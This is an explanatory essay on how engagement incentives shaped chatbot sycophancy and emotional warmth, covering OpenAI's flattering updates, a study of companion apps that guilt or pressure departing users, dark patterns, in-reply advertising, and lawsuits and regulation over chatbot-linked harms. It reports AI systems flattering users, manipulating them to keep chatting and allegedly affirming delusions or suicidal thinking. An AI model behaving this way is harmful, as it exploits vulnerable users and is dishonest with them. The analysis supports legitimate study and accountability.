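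OpenAI restored a version called GG, from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

GG was apparently also the 27 March update that Lopez suspects set off the wave of "awakened" personas. If so, it's easy to see why the wave continued after April, since OpenAI had gone back from the widely mocked version to the one in use when the wave began.

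### What was an accident and what was a choice

The flattery looks like an accident of training. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was supposed to avoid it, no account describes anyone asking for it, and the company reversed the update even though its test users had liked it. If OpenAI had wanted a flattering chatbot, it would probably have made the flattery less obvious.

OpenAI chose to count daily return as a sign of quality, but flattery can also raise daily return. When testers' judgments conflicted with the measurements, the company chose to follow the measurements and go ahead with the release. It had also had time to prepare a better test, since a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had looked at the issue even earlier, when the companion app Replika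 used OpenAI's technology and its users became dependent on their companions. She told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

Keeping GG is the clearest case of a company knowingly accepting a flattering style, but it's poor evidence that OpenAI wanted one. Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, GG's flattery was a side effect, because OpenAI would evidently have kept GG for its mathematics even without the flattery. HH is harder to judge. The employees' statements suggest that the return rate mattered a great deal, but users also preferred HH's replies, and the Times does not say how large either advantage was.

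Even a small advantage could have been tempting, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. A version that brought back one more user in every hundred would have added about 5 million people.

### The colder model and the protests

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users called GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

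In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had been able to reduce the serious mental health problems, and users could soon choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed in December.

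The best evidence that a warm style pays is this message, which the head of the product did not write for the public and which linked a cooler chatbot to weaker use. It doesn't measure the effect of warmth, though, because rival chatbots were improving at the same time and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than warmth. OpenAI could have separated these causes by randomly assigning users to a warm or a cool version of the same model. If it did, the results aren't public.

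By May 2026 OpenAI had retired GPT-4o again, causing users more distress. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) quotes a user who called the model's end "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

### Do users ask for the style?

A company can answer its critics by pointing to these protests. People demanded the warm chatbot back after the company removed it, so it seems unfair to accuse the company of imposing warmth on them. OpenAI had also said in its first account that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people, and had promised to let users choose from several.

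But the users wanted different things. The people in the A/B test liked HH on average, the most vocal users hated it, and those who protested in August had become attached to GPT-4o over months. The last group may be small. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is still about 1.2 million people, which is enough for a loud campaign.

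Their demand also came partly from what OpenAI had already given them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people randomly assigned a friendly chatbot ended up wanting more AI companionship. Someone who protests after a year with GPT-4o may sincerely prefer it, but might never have missed it if the default had been less friendly from the start.

Personality settings give users more control, but they don't show what everyone wants, because many people keep the default. A fairer test would show new users the personalities in random order, with none preselected, and ask them a month later whether they would choose the same one again. If most people picked the warm style and would choose it again, the evidence that users want it would be much stronger.

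### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companies that sell companionship have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first looked at real conversations on three chatbot services and found an explicit goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the heaviest users are the most likely to say goodbye.

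The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two people read the companions' replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
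| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, the first five apps gave manipulative replies to 37.4% of goodbyes, but most conversations don't include a goodbye. If 12% do, about 4% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply to one. In very long conversations, where more than half of users say goodbye, the figure would be nearer 20%.

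De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these answers keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative answers taken from the apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the same manipulative answers or a neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

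| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user by the arm) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to reply | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
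| Neglect (pleads that it needs the user) | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained part of the effect of the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who told the pleading companion to take care of itself.

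A long acquaintance wasn't necessary either. In another experiment, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Using guilt or restraint to keep users from saying goodbye may lose a company money. In the earlier example of a $10 subscription, the average subscriber paid $200 when 5% cancelled each month. If these tactics raised cancellations to 6%, that would fall to $167, in return for about a minute of extra conversation at each goodbye. The extra minute has some direct value if the app shows advertisements. Appealing to curiosity looks much more profitable, because it kept people talking longest without increasing their desire to leave the app.

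However, people stated these intentions after reading two lines about an invented company, and nobody checked who later cancelled. The neutral answer in that experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the curiosity message look better by comparison.

De Freitas and colleagues think that the apps' aims explain their behaviour, because Flourish, a self-described wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never manipulated users. The comparison shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but not that the other companies wrote the manipulative replies or trained their models to produce them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write Character.ai's characters. If a character is written as a jealous lover, a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction will make it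 object when someone leaves, without further instruction. Replika is harder to excuse in this way, because it offers one companion whose manner the company itself determines, and almost a third of its answers were manipulative.

### Manipulative design in ordinary chatbots

Joshi and colleagues extended the search to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. They collected dark patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other products, and listed 37 that could occur in a chatbot. The list has five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading people about information, prolonging use, simulating feelings, and pushing people to pay.

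ChatGPT has ended replies with teasers that resemble the companions' curiosity message, offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. ChatGPT and Claude also often end with a question or a suggested next step. Replika gives people credits for their companion's clothes and furniture if they log in every day for a week.

The list is a guide to what to look for, and the report does not measure how common each pattern is. Its definitions are also broad. When a user asked about furniture for a particular style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, as a human decorator would, and the report counts this as prompting people to reveal more than they intended. The report acknowledges that such questions can be helpful, and says there is no evidence so far of companies deliberately targeting users at vulnerable moments.

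Joshi and colleagues write that dark patterns can emerge from a chatbot's behaviour without any designer meaning to deceive. They add that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices are often behind them. This fits the history of HH, where the behaviour was unplanned but depended on a reward signal that OpenAI had added.

One of their examples is more clearly a product decision, because it involves a layout that no language model produced. During long sessions, ChatGPT sometimes asks whether it is a good time for a break. The button for continuing, "Keep chatting", is large and black, while the option to stop is plain text that reads "This was helpful".

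### What the companies promise

OpenAI introduced the same pop-up as evidence of its good intentions. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

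The October goal of 5% more daily users didn't break a promise, since OpenAI had never said it ignored such figures. But how often people return to a chatbot doesn't show whether they have a new coding problem or have come to miss the conversation. This problem gets worse once the figure becomes a target, because a team that needs more daily users by December can get them with better answers or a friendlier manner, and the friendlier manner may well be quicker.

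OpenAI's Model Spec goes further, committing the company to optimise replies for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". How much this commitment rules out depends largely on who decides what is beneficial. An hour of comfort for a lonely person might count, and so might an hour of flattery if the person enjoys it. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover the many other companies that build products on OpenAI's models and write their own system prompts.

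Anthropic has adopted a similar standard. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company is aiming for, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion. In practice, though, the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favoured nor screened out disempowering answers.

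### When the reply can carry an advertisement

Advertising makes these promises harder to keep, especially when it gives a company a reason to influence what the chatbot recommends. In August 2025, the interviewer in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* still treated it as an open question whether ChatGPT would ever show ads. In 2026, OpenAI announced that the free versions would show them. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai already carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues examined them.

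People can usually recognise an advertisement placed next to a chatbot's reply, and it doesn't change the reply's wording. Companies can also put advertisements inside the reply, written in the chatbot's voice. Tang, Shin and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 179 people, and many of them did not notice the advertisements. If the tired woman's chatbot recommended a particular career coach in the same kind tone as the rest of its advice, she might take the recommendation as the opinion of someone on her side.

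Even without paid placement, users can't easily tell where a recommendation comes from. Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT suggested products and shops before it had any advertising. A suggestion might reflect the user's history, ordinary search results, a commercial agreement or the model's training, and the reply looks the same in each case. The influence could come from the model's weights or from the product, and a user who asks the chatbot which it was may get just another plausible answer.

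### What outsiders can check

Some promises can be tested. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and the company reports that its newer models do better. Anyone can also send a chatbot a bad business plan to see whether it praises the plan, or say goodbye two hundred times and count how often it tries to prolong the conversation.

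Such tests examine replies, so they can't show why a company preferred one version of a model to another. To learn that, outsiders would need to know how much weight each reward signal had, what the A/B tests found and what the people who approved the release knew. OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies, but its longer account mentions "usage patterns" only as one thing that A/B tests measure. The public learned from four employees who spoke to reporters that people came back more often to the flattering version.

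## Who answers for a chatbot's influence?

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over test results and internal messages that outsiders would not otherwise see. It can also require a court to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot wrote. One of the first widely reported rulings on that question involved a dispute over the price of a plane ticket.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after the journey. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page that explained this.

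In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his summary, although later accounts often attribute it to the airline. He called the argument remarkable and rejected it.

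The tribunal member reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that a company must take reasonable care to keep its website accurate, whether the information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also didn't explain why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. Moffatt received $812.02, including interest and fees.

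Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know. His reasoning would be the same whether the mistake came from a model's weights, a system prompt or an out-of-date script.

But the decision offers little help to someone influenced by a chatbot's manner. Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires an untrue or misleading statement. If a chatbot wrongly told the tired woman that her employer had to pay her for three months after she resigned, she could make a similar claim against the company that ran it. She would find it harder to argue that "Trust yourself" was untrue.

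### A defective app or a harmful idea?

Megan Garcia's lawsuit concerned a chatbot's manner as well as its words. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company that runs the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused his death.

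The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply. Courts also generally don't treat words and ideas as products. One court rejected a claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But the thing that delivers them can be a product. After a Lyft driver hit someone, a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was that the app had distracted the driver, not that it had expressed a harmful idea.

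In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida adopted this distinction. The court treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The table shows how the court sorted her complaints and which part of the system each feature probably belongs to.

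| Complaint | How the order treats it | Probable layer |
|---|---|---|
| The app doesn't confirm users' ages | Design | Product |
| Users have no way to report problems | Design | Product |
| Users can't exclude indecent content | Design | Product |
| Characters have human mannerisms, such as "Uhm" | Design | Post-training or instructions |
| Characters had sexual conversations with Sewell and made remarks about suicide | Content | Weights, instructions and the user's words together |

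The first three are easy to classify because describing them doesn't require quoting a reply. A persona is harder because it is a tendency to say certain things in a certain way. The court counted "Uhm" as design, even though it is a word in a reply. A habit of declaring love could be design for the same reason, since a developer can train or instruct a model to do either. But a declaration of love is also an expression, and the court excluded expressions.

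One possible solution is to distinguish a single reply from a tendency. A complaint about one reply would concern expression, while a complaint that a chatbot declares love to most 14-year-olds who talk to it for long enough would concern a property of the system, which the company could measure and correct before release. But a publisher can also have a measurable tendency, such as choosing bleak novels, and courts wouldn't call its catalogue a defective product. Treating a chatbot differently would require a further reason, perhaps that no author chose its words.

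### Do a chatbot's words count as speech?

The companies also relied on the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech. The judge accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why words generated by a language model are speech. She drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which said that an algorithm programmed to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out the platform owner's expressive choice, but that it is less clear whether any person has made such a choice when the owner asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful". The judge left the question open, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

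*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. It presents the companies' argument that the First Amendment should block the suit, as it has blocked similar claims against other media for decades.

A company weakens its speech defence if it also says that nobody chose its chatbot's words, because it is then harder to argue that anyone was speaking. If it instead claims the words as its own expression, it can hardly disown them. The company can partly avoid this difficulty by relying on its users' right to receive information, since readers can have an interest in a text whoever or whatever produced it.

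### The model as a component

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the technology behind the model and the computing power to run it. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helped to integrate the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough for the claim against Google to continue.

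This part of the order comes closest to the dispute about model and product. It identifies the defect as the humanlike nature of the language model built into the app, while elsewhere the order treats humanlike mannerisms as a design choice in the app. A court can do both, because a defect in a component, such as a car's brakes, is also a defect in the whole product. In Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers said the core issue was whether the language model itself was a defective product, although the order's conclusion refers to the app.

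In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether either was defective.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. They said ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him detailed instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied causing his death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, among other things, and pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask about suicide or self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

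The argument about the terms is weak, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. The argument about causation is more serious. Vulnerable people may turn to chatbots more than others do, and a court can't observe how one boy's life would have gone without ChatGPT. Engineers could send his messages to a more careful version of the model to see how it would have replied. The replies could show that a safer design was available, but not what he would have done.

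Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue while hers proceeded in a state court. He reasoned that encouraging delusions that lead to another person's death is not necessarily the same issue as encouraging delusions that lead to suicide. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had done either. The state court has combined the mother's case with a dozen others against OpenAI.

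Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim that depends partly on ChatGPT's style. The pastor says ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. If the advice was wrong, his case resembles Moffatt's. The religious language might help explain why he believed it.

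The number of cases is growing quickly. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated and that their complaints share long identical passages, so the suits are not independent assessments of the evidence. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on behalf of families and users. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations in these complaints.

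### What California stops a company from saying

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

Those three verbs cover the developer, anyone who trains a downloaded copy further, and a company that puts the result in an app. None of these parties can avoid liability by saying that the model acted by itself.

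The law was precautionary. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before their vote, found no case in which the defence had succeeded and cited Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried it. Technet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that under the bill courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. The final text allows such evidence. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the Senate's changes by 78 votes to none.

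The exception leaves companies with many possible defences. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In the Raine case, OpenAI mainly blames the user and denies causation and foreseeability. The law still allows all three arguments, and none relies on blaming an autonomous AI. A company may also turn the forbidden defence into a permitted one. Instead of arguing that the model decided by itself to encourage her, it can argue that no reasonable test would have shown that the model might do so. A court can at least check that claim by asking which tests the company ran and what they found.

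Under AB 316, a plaintiff suing a company still has to prove a legal wrong, such as carelessness or a defect, and show that it caused the harm.

### Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

European law goes further by banning some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

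In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) considers how a court could find an intention behind a chatbot's behaviour. The court could look at what the designer wanted or at the product's stated purpose. Replika's app store page, for example, promised users "an actual emotional connection", so Krook thinks its maker directly intended users to become attached. A court could also look at the user's intention, as it would with someone who uses a hammer as a weapon.

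Intention could also be inferred from what the designer knew would probably happen. Krook borrows an example from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit the king. The hunter indirectly intends to kill the king. A designer who wants to give people an artificial friend may likewise indirectly intend to take up hours of their time. The weakest standard is negligence, which requires only that the designer could reasonably have foreseen the result.

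Krook mentions only the "objective" of distorting behaviour, but the Act's final wording adds "or the effect". A regulator examining OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could therefore start from what the update did to users, without having to find out whether anyone at the company had wanted to distort their decisions. The Act's explanatory notes add that a provider need not have intended the significant harm.

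The word "purposefully" still causes difficulty because it describes the technique. On a strict reading, someone must have chosen to manipulate, so behaviour that a model learned from users' ratings would fall outside the ban. On a broader reading, a technique can be purposeful if the system uses it systematically to get a result. In its 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, the European Commission favours the broader reading and accepts that a system may learn manipulation in training without anyone intending it. Because of the word "effect", a regulator doesn't have to find a person who wanted the distortion, but must still show that the behaviour was a manipulative technique and not an occasional bad reply.

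Harm and causation are further obstacles. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on an open model. Krook thinks his death would be hard to attribute to the chatbot alone because he was already in despair, and notes that it did not serve the company's interest in keeping his attention. The Act might also miss clearer manipulation that does less damage, such as companion apps that try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, because an extra minute of conversation is hardly a significant harm.

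China regulates the relationship between users and chatbots more directly, through rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to make emotional dependence or control of users' minds a design goal, and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Showing that a company broke the first rule requires evidence of its intent, but anyone can check the second by timing a session.

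### Whom do people blame?

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied what users themselves think. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, and read a selection closely to identify recurring ideas.

Some users called sycophancy a side effect of training on human ratings. Others called it a business decision to keep people engaged, and one of these quoted what they said were OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". A third group blamed users, either because a chatbot mirrors what they put in or because everyone's taste for praise shapes its behaviour. The model is not an agent with aims of its own in any of these explanations.

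The study can't show which explanation is most popular. The researchers estimated that only 0.05% of the discussion mentioned training on human feedback as the cause, but they relied on a keyword search and gave no comparable figures for the other two explanations. People who post about flattery on a ChatGPT forum have probably also thought about it more than most users.

Experiments suggest that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), the psychologist Minjoo Joo asked people about cases in which an AI had done something wrong. Those who saw the AI as more humanlike blamed it more. They gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, but they did not blame the company less when they rated each party separately.

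The difference matters because shares of blame must add up to 100%. If people assign the AI 20 more points, the other parties together must lose 20, even if nobody thinks better of the company. The experiments therefore offer only limited support for the fear that a humanlike persona protects its maker from blame. They also used brief descriptions of wrongdoing, and people who have spent a year confiding in a chatbot might judge it differently.

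### The nearest cause and the responsible party

The law doesn't have to divide responsibility this way. If a delivery driver causes a crash at work, the driver is the most direct cause, but the employer usually has to pay as well. Similarly, a company can be responsible for a chatbot's reply that none of its staff wrote or foresaw. Holding the company responsible is also practical, because a chatbot has no money and can't appear in court, whereas the company can pay compensation and change the model's weights or the product.

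A judgment against a company therefore doesn't show where the persuasive power came from. Moffatt won without anyone establishing how the chatbot had produced its answer. A judgment in a company's favour wouldn't show that its chatbot had no influence either. The plaintiff might have lost because there was no false statement, the risk wasn't foreseeable or there was too little proof of causation.

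The origin of the influence matters more when different companies made the model and the product. Suppose a wellbeing app runs a downloaded model, adds an instruction to support whatever users decide, and encourages the tired woman to resign. An expert could send her message a thousand times each to the app and to the same model without the instruction. If the app gives reckless encouragement in 70% of its replies and the model alone does so in 20%, most of the problem comes from the instruction, and the app's maker should answer for it. If the model alone does so in 65%, the model's developer has more to explain. The app's maker would still have to explain why it chose that model, since it could have run the same test before the woman used the app.
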